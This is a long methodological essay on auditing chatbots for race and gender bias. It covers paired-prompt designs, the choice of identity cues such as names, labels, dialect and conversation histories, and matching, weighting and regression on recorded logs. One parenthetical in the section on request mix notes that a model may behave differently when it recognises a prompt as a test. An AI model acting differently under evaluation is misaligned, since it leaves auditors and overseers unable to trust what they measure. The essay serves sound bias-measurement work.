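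The ratios for GPT-3.5 depended on the cutoff, the minimum rating an applicant needed to be selected. At a cutoff of 5, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. At a cutoff of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women about equally. At a cutoff of 3, there was hardly any difference by race or gender. The estimates were also imprecise. In the supplement to the 2025 article, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the exercise for 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and almost all of them could have broken the four-fifths rule at some cutoff.

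Even a precise ratio would not have shown the cause, because the women and minority applicants may have been better or worse qualified than the others. So the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black one could reveal the applicant's gender or race. When asked, the models mostly identified the invented applicants' race and gender as the researchers had intended.

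When applications were otherwise identical, the models rated women slightly higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones. Hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cutoffs. A model's ratings of the same application varied by about half a point between runs, so it took thousands of copies to detect average differences of a tenth of a point.

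Here, balancing replaced a set of unstable ratios with a small gap in a fairly consistent direction, rather than removing a disparity. The small gap doesn't explain the ratios. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real applications, GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratios hardly changed, so most of the raw disparity must have come from something else in the applications.

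The explanation may be real differences in qualifications, or the models may have reacted to subtler signs of race and gender. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict applicants' race and gender, and it did almost as well with the redacted applications as with the originals. Their paired experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed only the most obvious cues.

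### What identical requests leave out

Any audit that uses paired prompts has the same limit. It misses the part of a disparity that comes from what each group writes about and how they write. In the chatbot example, that part is much larger than the part the auditor measures.

Keeping the copies consistent can narrow the audit further. Eloundou and colleagues filtered out messages that implied the user's gender or race, and Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of a husband or wife. This is sensible because a request from "Anthony" that mentions being pregnant would confuse the comparison. But the auditor then does less testing on messages in which people reveal a lot about who they are.

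Most of these audits also stop at the first response. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of opening messages from both groups A and B, and that rephrasing always gets an answer. If half of A's refused users rephrase and 80% of B's do, 5% of A's users end up without help, compared with 2% of B's. A small difference in the first response can also disappear after one follow-up question. An auditor could add the same scripted follow-up to every copy, but real users would react to the response they got.

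The result also depends on which requests the auditor sends. Suppose a model refuses group B four points more often on medical requests and no more often on coding requests. An audit with equal numbers of each will find a gap of two points. If only a tenth of real requests are medical, the average gap in use is 0.4 points. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the results to match real use, but only if they know what real use looks like. (A model may also behave differently if it recognises an artificial prompt as a test.)

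Small changes in wording can matter as much as the topic. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" to "suggest some simple projects for ece", the difference between the responses to Ashley and Anthony disappeared, which would have been hard to predict from reading the two messages. A finding from a handful of prompts may therefore be weak evidence about the next prompt, even if the auditor sampled each tested prompt a thousand times.

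Whole audits can disagree in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names, while Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. The second result held when the team reworded the instructions, left out the interviews and replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. But Gaebler and colleagues asked for a considered rating of a teacher's full application, while Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word decision on an entry-level applicant to a large company. They may also have used different releases of the model. Each result could be right for its own task, but neither supports a general claim about which applicants GPT-3.5 prefers.

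### The case for isolating the cue

Defenders of paired prompts usually argue that the design is meant to leave these things out. If ChatGPT gets the same request from Ashley and Anthony, but suggests childcare projects to Ashley half the time and to Anthony one time in twenty, the request can't explain the difference. An auditor working from recorded conversations can adjust for dozens of features, but some unrecorded difference might still explain the gap.

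Keeping the requests and names the same also helps a developer see whether a change to the model worked. Eloundou and colleagues compared versions of four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred responses. On the tasks they selected, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly three to twelve times less common afterwards. They could attribute the drop to the training because the requests and names hadn't changed. If they had used a new sample of chats for each version, they would also have had to show that the drop didn't come from users asking for fewer stories.

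The defence is convincing when an audit finds a gap, but less so when it finds none. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that deletes every name and pronoun from an application before rating it. Changing the names could not affect its ratings, so it would pass a paired audit. It could still give lower ratings for a way of speaking or a previous job that is more common in one group. For this reason, Gaebler and colleagues describe the method as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact.

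## Choosing how to signal identity

A paired audit that swaps Ashley for Anthony shows how a model reacts to those two names. To conclude that the model reacted to the user's gender, the auditor has to assume that the cue changed the user's apparent group and nothing else that matters to the answer. No cue fully meets this condition. A name can also suggest class, age or foreign origin. A dialect changes the wording of the request, and an earlier conversation can add 200 words on an unrelated subject.

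Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, call this assumption excludability, which means that people respond to a name because of the race it suggests and not because of some other factor. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe a closely related condition and point out that telling people one thing often changes their beliefs about other things. For example, survey respondents who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is.

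### What else a name suggests

Researchers can pretest a name by showing it to people on its own and asking what sort of person they imagine. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, collected 44,170 ratings of 600 names from about 4,000 people in the United States, asking about each named person's likely race, income, education and citizenship. The answers show whether people recognise the intended group and whether the names differ in what else they suggest. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was white. If a model treats "Jose Rodriguez" worse than "Greg Walsh", it may be reacting to supposed citizenship.

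Names also suggest class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which Americans associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Respondents still placed Black names in a lower class than white names when told that both people had a high school diploma, or that both had a degree from a state university. A degree from an Ivy League university narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

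Names chosen to signal race can also signal age, even in the best-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, found that people imagined younger applicants for the study's Black names than for its white names. Of the 228 names Johfre tested, Leroy was the only one that people clearly associated with a Black person over 40.

An auditor could try to choose names that differ only in race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, shows that this is partly possible. In New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, and the share was the same for Jabari. But only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. Comparing the two names would help show whether class matters. However, Gaddis also found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if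 it is common among highly educated Black mothers, so removing the class signal can weaken the race signal.

A weak signal usually makes a gap look smaller than it is, as *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) points out. If a model refuses users it takes to be Black four percentage points more often, and a first name gives that impression 75% of the time, the auditor will measure a gap of three points. Among Gaddis's respondents, adding a distinctively Black surname raised recognition from 75% to 82.5%, which would bring the measured gap to 3.3 points.

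Some evidence suggests that class is less of a problem than the pretests imply. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks first names by how often employers contacted applicants in a large résumé experiment. Race and sex explained nearly all of the variation between names. The class that people associate with a name varies widely within each race, so if employers were reacting to class, some Black names should have done noticeably better than others. The paper acknowledges that employers could still have reacted to some other feature closely tied to race and sex. Résumés also give employers direct evidence of education and experience, while in a short question to a chatbot, the name may be the only clue to the user's class.

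Pretests on people don't establish how a model interprets a name. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed the same 30 names to ten volunteers and four models. The volunteers and the models recognised the intended race every time. The volunteers judged Black names to be lower status in 56% of ratings, while the models did so in anywhere from 0% to 93%. The same list of names can therefore signal class strongly to one model and not at all to another. The volunteers also took Hispanic names to be foreign 95% of the time, so Morla and colleagues did not interpret any of their Hispanic results as effects of race.

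Asking the model what a name signals is useful but not sufficient. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that a model's recognition of a name shows that the cue registered, not that the name is common in the group. Auditors need population records to establish that. A model may also associate a surname with an elite university without favouring the applicant who has it, a distinction that *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) draws. A pretest can therefore identify a possible rival explanation for a gap, but the auditor still has to check whether it affected the decisions.

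### One set of questions, four kinds of cue

If cues were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter much which one an auditor chose. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. They began with 501 questions asking for healthcare, salary or legal advice, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city and the wording. They then added the four kinds of cue:

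- **Names.** A line of stored memory gave the user's first name. The researchers used three published lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race (Black or white) and gender.
- **Explicit labels.** A similar line described the user, for example as "a Black male". There were 23 wordings.
- **Conversation histories.** Real conversations with Black and white Americans, from two public datasets, came before the question.
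- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated each question into African American English, and a native speaker checked the translations. These signalled race but not gender.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue shifted the average answer from the answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same questions, in the same proportions.

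| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, different sets of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

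The kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled did. A Black name and a white name had nearly the same effect, presumably because both added the same sort of line to the prompt. A second list of names was therefore a poor test of whether a finding depended on using names as the cue.

The correlation for dialect probably exaggerates how much dialect differs from names. Each question had one dialect version but 100 versions with a Black name from each list, so the average answer to the dialect version is much noisier, and noise lowers correlations.

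The researchers also compared average outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The gender gap also reversed between cues in eight of the nine. GPT-5.2's results varied far less between repeated runs than between cues, so randomness in its answers doesn't explain the differences.

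Some of these reversals are small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratio of Black to white users' figures ranged from 0.999 to 1.018 depending on the cue. On a salary of $90,000, Black users' figures would range from $90 less to about $1,600 more. OLMo's salary advice varied more, from 8% less to 0.6% more.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated how often an auditor with only one cue would go wrong by comparing each cue's conclusion with the one that most cues supported for the same task and model. The single cue disagreed in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as misstating the direction of the gap, but they count three possible conclusions (favouring one group, favouring the other, or parity), so the disagreements can include cues that found a gap where most found none. The majority is also an imperfect standard, because names supplied three of the seven or eight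 cues in most comparisons. The three lists of names behaved almost identically, which helps explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority.

### Did the models recognise the cues?

One reason for the differences may be that some cues barely suggest race to a model. The researchers gave the models the same prompts again and asked each to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. This table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue that each model attributed to a Black user:

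| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Conversation history (two datasets) | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These figures are much lower than the perfect recognition that Morla and colleagues found for names. But Morla and colleagues showed each name alone and asked what it suggested, while Tonneau and colleagues put the name before an unrelated question. An auditor should therefore pretest a cue inside the prompts that the audit will use.

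In a separate classification question, OLMo never identified the writer of a dialect question as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of any model. It recommended salaries about 8% lower for questions in dialect than for the same questions in standard English with no cue. The wording may have affected the advice without OLMo inferring the user's race, but the classification answers are only indirect evidence of what influenced that advice.

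Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that a cue can reveal an effect of perceived race only when it changes which race the decision-maker perceives. By that standard, OLMo's dialect gap may not be an effect of perceived race, but someone who writes in that dialect would still get the lower figure.

### What the regression leaves out

Tonneau and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much the answers depended on the cue, on the race the model inferred, and on the prompt's reading level, a score based on the length of its sentences and words. For each model and task, they fitted an equation of this form:

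answer = a × (model infers a Black user) + b × (cue signals a Black user) + c × (reading level) + a constant for each question

Because of the constant, the equation compares different versions of the same question. It also had terms for prompts with no cue and for users whose race the model called unknown. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race in seven. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferring a Black user was associated with an extra $1,239, while the coefficient for cued race was $238. In Llama's healthcare advice, the figures were 5.0 and 0.4 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the models' answers followed the models' inferences more closely than the group the cue was meant to signal.

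The coefficient for cued race, b, measures only the part of the cue's effect that does not pass through the model's inference about the user's race. A cue can change the answer by leading the model to infer that the user is Black, but the equation holds inferred race, the mediator, fixed. The small b is therefore not evidence that the cue hardly mattered.

Suppose that GPT-5.2's two coefficients are causal effects that apply to every kind of cue, and that white labels never lead it to infer a Black user. Black labels do so 99.3% of the time, so a Black label would add about $1,230 (0.993 × $1,239) through the inference and $238 in other ways. Its total effect would be $1,468, about six times the coefficient for cued race.

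Every version of the regression that Tonneau and colleagues report includes inferred race, so none gives the cue's total effect. An auditor who wants the total effect should compare average answers under the Black and white versions of the cue, as the researchers do in their outcome ratios.

Adjusting for reading level causes a similar problem. Translating a question into dialect lowered its reading level by about two-thirds of a school grade, and adding a conversation raised it by about five grades. If a model gives different advice because of a dialect's sentence structure, holding reading level fixed removes part of the dialect's effect. The conversations were also longer, more positive and more polite than the questions alone, so the coefficient for reading level may include the effects of those features.

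The coefficient for inferred race does not isolate the effect of that inference either, because the inferences were not randomly assigned. The names that lead a model to infer a Black user may also be the ones that most strongly suggest low income. The estimate can also depend heavily on what else the regression includes. In OLMo's legal advice, inferring a Black user was associated with 1.7 points fewer favourable answers before the researchers adjusted for reading level, and 4.8 points more afterwards.

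The coefficient from a regression on the dialect prompts alone can be misleading. In that regression, Llama recommended salaries $11,057 lower when it inferred that the user was Black. But each question had only one dialect version, so the regression compared different questions, and Llama may have been more likely to infer a Black user when the question was about a badly paid job.

### A second comparison of cues

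*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's race, gender or age to seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1. Four of these cues used a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the system prompt, where a developer puts instructions, or in the user's own message. The other two used an earlier conversation, either real or written by a language model. The researchers collected more than 10 million responses to 1,666 questions about advice, medical claims, personal disputes and writing about politics.

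Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the answers given under different cues, while Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the shifts that cues caused. The higher correlations don't show that the cues had more similar effects, because most of the variation in answers comes from the questions. A software engineer will get a higher salary figure than a cashier under any cue, so two cues can give highly correlated answers even if their effects are unrelated.

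The differences Weeber and colleagues found between groups depended heavily on the choice of cue. They tested eight tasks for each of three characteristics, making 24 comparisons. Names in the system prompt produced one significant difference, not much more than the 0.24 expected by chance at their 1% threshold. Explicit statements in the user's message produced 20. Real conversations produced nine, and another cue identified the same differences between groups in only two of those nine.

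On the personal disputes and the political writing, Black users often scored higher than white users when conversations signalled identity, but lower when explicit statements did. The researchers had only five conversations for each group and didn't control their subjects, so some of the differences may come from what the conversations were about.

The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of identity as a request for a personalised answer. Someone who writes "I am a woman" before asking about a symptom has probably mentioned it for a reason. If models do this, a gap that appears only with explicit statements may be weak evidence about users who never mention their gender.

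### A clean label or a realistic cue

An explicit label makes it easy to see what changed, because it adds a few words and leaves the question itself the same. All three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested also recognised it far more often than any other cue. But few people begin a question by stating their race. Names, dialects and past conversations are closer to what a chatbot receives in ordinary use, though more realistic cues usually introduce more differences besides identity.

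Whether the extra features are a flaw depends on what the auditor wants to know. A developer checking whether storing a user's gender in memory changes the advice should test that exact label. An auditor who wants to separate race from class could state the user's income or education and vary it independently of the name. But if the auditor wants to know how Black users fare in practice, removing every sign of class or dialect could remove part of the disparity they are trying to measure. Crabtree and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2022 paper, since racial discrimination may work partly by associating Black people with lower status.

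Leavitt shows that this choice can determine the result. In an experiment on political campaigns, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the comparison held the candidates' other traits equal, but did show one when it let those traits vary with ethnicity. Both are causal effects, but only the second includes the influence of the traits that vary with ethnicity.

A realistic cue may still represent only some members of the group. Gaddis reports that 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name more common among Black families than white ones. Many Black Americans don't use African American English, and some people who use it aren't Black. An audit that relies on names like Lakisha and Jamal, or on dialect, may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats a Black user called Ashley who writes in standard English.

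Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting a separate result for each, along with the range. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when results are pooled across cues, just as they can across topics. The pooled figure also depends on how many prompts the auditor created for each cue. Dialect accounted for only 14,440 of the 14.8 million prompts in their study, so it would have had almost no effect on an average over all of them.

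Reporting results separately for each cue also lets readers find the one that matches their own product, such as a chatbot that is given its users' names but keeps no record of past conversations. If a gap appears with every cue, a reaction to the group becomes a more plausible explanation, because each cue brings different extra features. If the gap appears only with dialect, the auditor can test informal wording that doesn't suggest a particular race. A similar gap there would suggest that the model is reacting to informality, which could affect many other users.

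## Matching and regression on recorded conversations

An auditor can vary identity cues only if they can send prompts to the model. An auditor who has only a log of past conversations, perhaps because the company has retired the model, can't resend Anthony's request under Ashley's name. They have to find similar requests from the two groups in the log and compare the model's responses.

The methods for comparing recorded conversations come mostly from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers compare people who did and did not receive a treatment. Nobody can assign a user to a group the way a doctor assigns a drug. But *Matching with Text Data* (Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues, 2019) argues that these methods are still useful where no experiment is possible even in principle, because researchers have to define exactly what they are comparing to use them.

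Suppose a log contains 2,000 requests:

| | Group B | Group A | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical requests | 216 of 900 refused (24%) | 20 of 100 refused (20%) | +4 points |
| Coding requests | 10 of 500 refused (2%) | 30 of 500 refused (6%) | −4 points |
| All requests | 226 of 1,400 refused (16.1%) | 50 of 600 refused (8.3%) | +7.8 points |

The model refuses B more often on medical requests and A more often on coding requests. Much of the raw gap comes from topic, because B sent nine times as many medical requests as A. But auditors who adjust for topic could correctly calculate a gap of +1.1, 0, −1.9 or −2.7 points, depending on their method.

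### Exact matching

In exact matching, the auditor compares each request only with requests that have the same values on the chosen features. Here the only feature is topic. For each of B's requests, the auditor looks up how often the model refused A's requests on that topic. At A's rates, the model would have refused 180 of B's medical requests and 30 of B's coding requests, or 210 in total. It refused 226. The 16 extra refusals, divided by 1,400 requests, give the gap of +1.1 points.

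This calculation uses each of A's 100 medical requests nine times. An auditor who doesn't want to reuse requests can match one-to-one without replacement, pairing each of A's requests with a different request from B on the same topic and discarding the rest. That produces 100 medical pairs and 500 coding pairs, and leaves out 800 of B's medical requests. If the auditor picks B's requests at random, the expected gap is:

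(100 × 4 − 500 × 4) / 600 = −2.7 points

The sign has changed because the pairs have A's mix of topics, which is mostly coding.

After matching, the auditor should check that the groups really are alike on the chosen features. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference:

(average in B − average in A) / √((variance in B + variance in A) / 2)

A common rule of thumb, described in *Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024), is that the standardised difference for every feature should be between −0.1 and 0.1. Before matching, 64% of B's requests and 17% of A's are medical, a standardised difference of 1.1. After either kind of exact matching, the difference is zero.

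The balance check can catch serious errors. Suppose the auditor starts with B's medical requests and pairs each one with the most similar unused request from A, however different it is. A's medical requests run out after 100 pairs, so the next 500 pairs compare a medical request from B with a coding request from A. The expected gap is then 15.7 points, twice the raw gap. The check would show that all of B's matched requests are medical, compared with 17% of A's. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) shows that this kind of matching can stay biased even in large samples, and warns that the usual confidence intervals don't reflect the bias.

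### Nearest-neighbour matching

Exact matches are rare when the features include length, reading level or the time of day. In nearest-neighbour matching, the auditor pairs each request with the most similar one from the other group. Auditors often measure similarity with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each feature by how much it varies and allows for correlations between features. The auditor can also set a *caliper*, the maximum distance allowed between matched requests.

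The result can depend on the order of matching. Suppose A has requests of 100 and 120 words, B has requests of 115 and 200 words, and the caliper is 30 words. Only B's 115-word request is close enough to match either of A's, so the auditor pairs it with whichever of A's requests comes first, and the other goes unmatched.

Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, measured how much the matching order affects the estimate in simulated studies of 100 to 400 people. They matched each data set 100 times, each time in a random order. In the worst setting, the middle 95% of the odds ratios typically covered a range of 1.25, when the true ratio was 1. An analyst could therefore try different orders until one gave a convenient answer. The researchers recommend fixing the order in advance or taking the median of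 many random orders.

Matching software can also discard requests without warning. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its simulations, in which the matching program silently dropped people whose best match was already taken. An auditor should report how many requests from each group remain after matching, along with the balance check.

Matched groups can pass the balance check and still give an unreliable estimate. In simulations for *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), the average standardised difference after matching was below 0.035 for all five features, well within the usual limit. The confidence intervals still excluded the true value too often, because small mismatches remained within the pairs.

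### Propensity scores and weighting

Close neighbours become harder to find as the auditor adds features. The *propensity score*, which Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983, reduces all the features to one number. Here it is the probability that a request with those features came from group B. That probability is 0.9 for medical requests and 0.5 for coding requests. With many features, auditors usually estimate it by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

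Among requests with the same score, both groups should have the same mix of features on average. The auditor can therefore match on the score alone, or sort requests into strata by score. According to d'Alessandro and colleagues, some researchers have measured discrimination using such strata, and others using nearest neighbours. Two requests with the same score may still be quite different, such as a long coding request and a short medical one, so the auditor has to check balance on the original features as well as the score.

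The score can also supply weights, which avoids forming pairs. With p as the propensity score, the choice of weights determines which requests the comparison represents:

| Requests represented | Weight for B's requests | Weight for A's requests | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1/p | 1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| B's requests | 1 | p/(1 − p) | +1.1 points |
| A's requests | (1 − p)/p | 1 | −2.7 points |
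| Requests that either group might send | 1 − p | p | −1.9 points |

When the weights are set to represent all requests, each of A's medical requests counts ten times, so A's 100 represent all 1,000 medical requests. The balance check uses the weighted averages. Medical requests make up half of each group's weighted total, and the weighted refusal rate is 13% for both groups.

Weights can become very large when almost all requests of some kind come from one group. If A sends 2% of such requests, each one gets a weight of 50. If the auditor mistakenly estimates 1%, the weight becomes 100. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes how extreme weights amplify small errors in the propensity score. An auditor can instead calculate weights that balance the features directly. In 10,000 simulations for *Exact matching as an alternative to propensity score matching* (2025),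 the largest propensity weight ranged from 2.5 to 94, while the largest weight from exact balancing ranged from 1.1 to 3.2.

### How regression weights the topics

Many auditors would simply fit an equation with a term for group and a term for topic:

refusal = a + g × (request is from B) + c × (request is medical)

The coefficient g is the adjusted gap. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such an equation, estimates it at −1.9 points. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (Hazlett and Shinkre, 2024) shows that this calculation is equivalent to predicting each request's group from its topic, then using only the part of group membership that topic doesn't predict.

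For a medical request, the prediction is 0.9. With B coded as 1 and A as 0, the remainder is 0.1 for B's medical requests and −0.9 for A's. For coding requests it is 0.5 and −0.5. The coefficient is then:

g = sum of (outcome × remainder) / sum of (remainder²)

Take a topic with n requests, of which B sent a share pB and A a share pA, and write rB and rA for the refusal rates. B's requests contribute n × pB × pA × rB to the top line, and A's contribute −n × pA × pB × rA. Together they come to n × pA × pB × (rB − rA). The topic's contribution to the bottom line is n × pA × pB. Each topic's gap therefore has a weight equal to the topic's size times the two group shares:

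- Medical: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90
- Coding: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250

g = (90 × 4 − 250 × 4) / 340 = −1.9 points

The two topics have the same number of requests, but coding gets almost three times the weight. This makes sense if the true gap is the same in both topics, because comparing 500 requests with 500 gives a more precise estimate than comparing 900 with 100. But if the gaps differ, the regression still gives the most weight to the topic where the groups are most evenly mixed, which may not be the topic that matters most.

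The product of the two shares is the variance of a yes-or-no variable. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the general rule, which also applies to variables that aren't yes-or-no. A kind of request gets more weight when the variable of interest varies more within it. An auditor who has only an estimated probability that each user belongs to B would therefore face the same problem.

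The regression can pass a balance check on topic because its implied weights make about 26% of each group's requests medical. But neither group's real requests have that mix, and neither does the log as a whole.

### Whose experience each number describes

Each adjusted gap averages the same +4 and −4 points over a different mix of topics:

| Method | Medical share | Adjusted gap | Whose experience |
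|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by B's requests | 64% | +1.1 points | B's users, compared with A's users asking about the same topics |
| Weighting by all requests | 50% | 0 | The average request in the log |
| Regression with a topic term | 26% | −1.9 points | No actual group, but mostly topics that both groups ask about |
| One-to-one matching without replacement | 17% | −2.7 points | A's users, compared with B's users asking about the same topics |

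Two of these quantities have standard names, which Yao, Chu and colleagues (2020) define in *A Survey on Causal Inference*. The average over everyone is the average treatment effect, and the average over the treated group (here B) is the average treatment effect on the treated. The difference is easy to overlook. In *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies*, Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues (2024) warn medical researchers that using the same propensity score in different ways can produce estimates that mean different things.

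If B's users have complained about refusals, the most relevant figure is +1.1, because it describes the requests they send. An auditor who instead ran the regression, which gives −1.9, might tell them that the model favours their group. *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018) helps explain the gap. Regression tends to reverse the natural weights, so that the smaller group's figure counts for more. Here B sent 70% of the requests, but the regression gives B's figure a weight of 21% and A's a weight of 79%.

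One-to-one matching has a similar bias towards the smaller group. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, one-to-one matching with a caliper and without replacement is the most common form of propensity matching. An auditor who follows this custom may describe A's experience without having chosen to.

### When a regression extrapolates

In the refusal example, both groups asked about both topics, so every method had real requests to compare. A regression will also produce an answer when the groups barely overlap. Suppose an auditor scores the quality of six responses. Quality equals the length of the prompt up to a length of 3 and then stays at 3, whoever is asking:

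| | Prompt lengths | Quality of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Group B | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 3, 3 |

The model treats the groups identically, but the raw gap is +1 for B because B writes longer prompts. The only prompt length that both groups use is 3, and exact matching at that length gives a gap of 0.

A regression that assumes a straight line for length gives B an advantage of 0.4, but only because the true relationship between length and quality is curved. Quality rises by 1 for each unit of length among A's prompts and not at all among B's, while the regression fits a single slope of 0.2 to both. B's prompts are 3 units longer on average, so the regression attributes 0.6 of the raw gap to length and the remaining 0.4 to B.

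The usual balance check wouldn't reveal this, because the regression's implied weights give both groups an average length of 2.6. B's average can be that low, even though none of its prompts is shorter than 3, because its longest prompt has a negative weight. If the response to that prompt improved from 3 to 4, B's estimated advantage would fall from 0.40 to 0.13.

Hazlett and Shinkre explain that a negative weight arises when a straight-line prediction of group membership goes above 1 or below 0. For a prompt of length 7, the predicted probability that it came from B is 117%. They also caution that positive weights don't prove a comparison is sound. B's prompt of length 5 has a positive weight, but A has no prompt longer than 3 to compare it with.

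An auditor can find this problem before fitting any equation by plotting each group's prompt lengths. If the groups overlap only at a length of 3, the auditor can report the gap at that length and say that the log contains no evidence about how the model would treat long prompts from group A.

### Interaction terms

For the refusal example, the simplest remedy is to let the gap vary by topic. The auditor adds an *interaction term*, which is the group variable multiplied by the topic variable:

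refusal = a + g × B + c × (M − m) + d × B × (M − m)

Here B is 1 for a request from group B and 0 otherwise, M is 1 for a medical request and 0 otherwise, and m is the share of medical requests in the population of interest. The fitted gap, g, is −4 + 8m points. It is 0 when m is 50%, +1.1 at group B's share of 64%, and −2.7 at group A's share of 17%. The auditor can therefore choose whose experience to describe by setting m. If they forget to subtract m from M, g is −4, the gap for coding requests alone.

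Fitting a separate regression to each group and comparing the predictions gives the same estimates. Hazlett and Shinkre tested these methods on simulated data in which the effect ranged from −9 to +9 across seven strata and averaged zero. The ordinary regression gave about +2. The version with interactions was almost exactly right on average, and its estimates varied only about 5% more from sample to sample than those of the ordinary regression.

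Adding interactions doesn't solve the prompt-length problem, and can make it worse. The regression then fits a line with a slope of 1 to A's prompts and a flat line to B's. The gap is now +1 averaged over A's prompts and −0.5 over all the prompts. Over B's prompts it is −2, because A's line predicts a quality of 7 for a prompt of length 7. Hazlett and Shinkre also found that interactions failed in simulations with curved relationships, where matching still worked.

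### Matching followed by regression

Matching and regression can each correct some of the other's errors. Suppose the auditor of prompt lengths sorts them into two bins, up to 4 and over 4, and keeps only bins that contain both groups. This leaves A's prompts of 1, 2 and 3 and B's prompt of 3. Comparing averages gives B an advantage of 1, because A's remaining prompts are still shorter on average. But quality is linear in length within this narrower range, so a regression on the four remaining prompts gives the correct answer of 0.

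Wan's 2024 simulations show the same benefit on a larger scale. The outcome had a complicated relationship with five features, and the true effect was 1. A simple regression on the unmatched data estimated the effect at 1.37 on average. After matching with a commonly recommended caliper, the same regression was nearly unbiased, even though it still had the wrong functional form.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines a model of the outcome with the propensity score. For each group, the auditor predicts the outcome for every request in the log, then uses the group's actual responses to correct the average prediction:

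corrected average for B = average prediction + sum over B's requests of [(actual − predicted) / p] / N

N is the number of requests in the whole log. The calculation for A uses 1 − p in place of p. The method is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the propensity score is correct.

Suppose the outcome model in the refusal example ignores topic and predicts 16.1% for all requests under B and 8.3% under A. With the correct propensity scores, the correction lowers B's figure by 3.1 points and raises A's by 4.7. Both become 13%, so the estimated gap is 0, which is correct for the average request. The estimated gap is also 0 if the propensity score ignores topic but the outcome model uses the correct rate for each topic. If both ignore topic, the estimate is the raw gap of 7.8 points.

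The auditor cannot make this correction for prompts of length 7. A never sends them, so 1 − p is zero and the auditor cannot check the prediction against any response to A.

### The dispute over propensity-score matching

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that matching on the propensity score can make groups less alike. Suppose two groups each have one man and one woman, so they are perfectly balanced. Everyone has the same propensity score, so matching on it is the same as choosing at random. A researcher who keeps one person from each group has a 50% chance of comparing a man with a woman.

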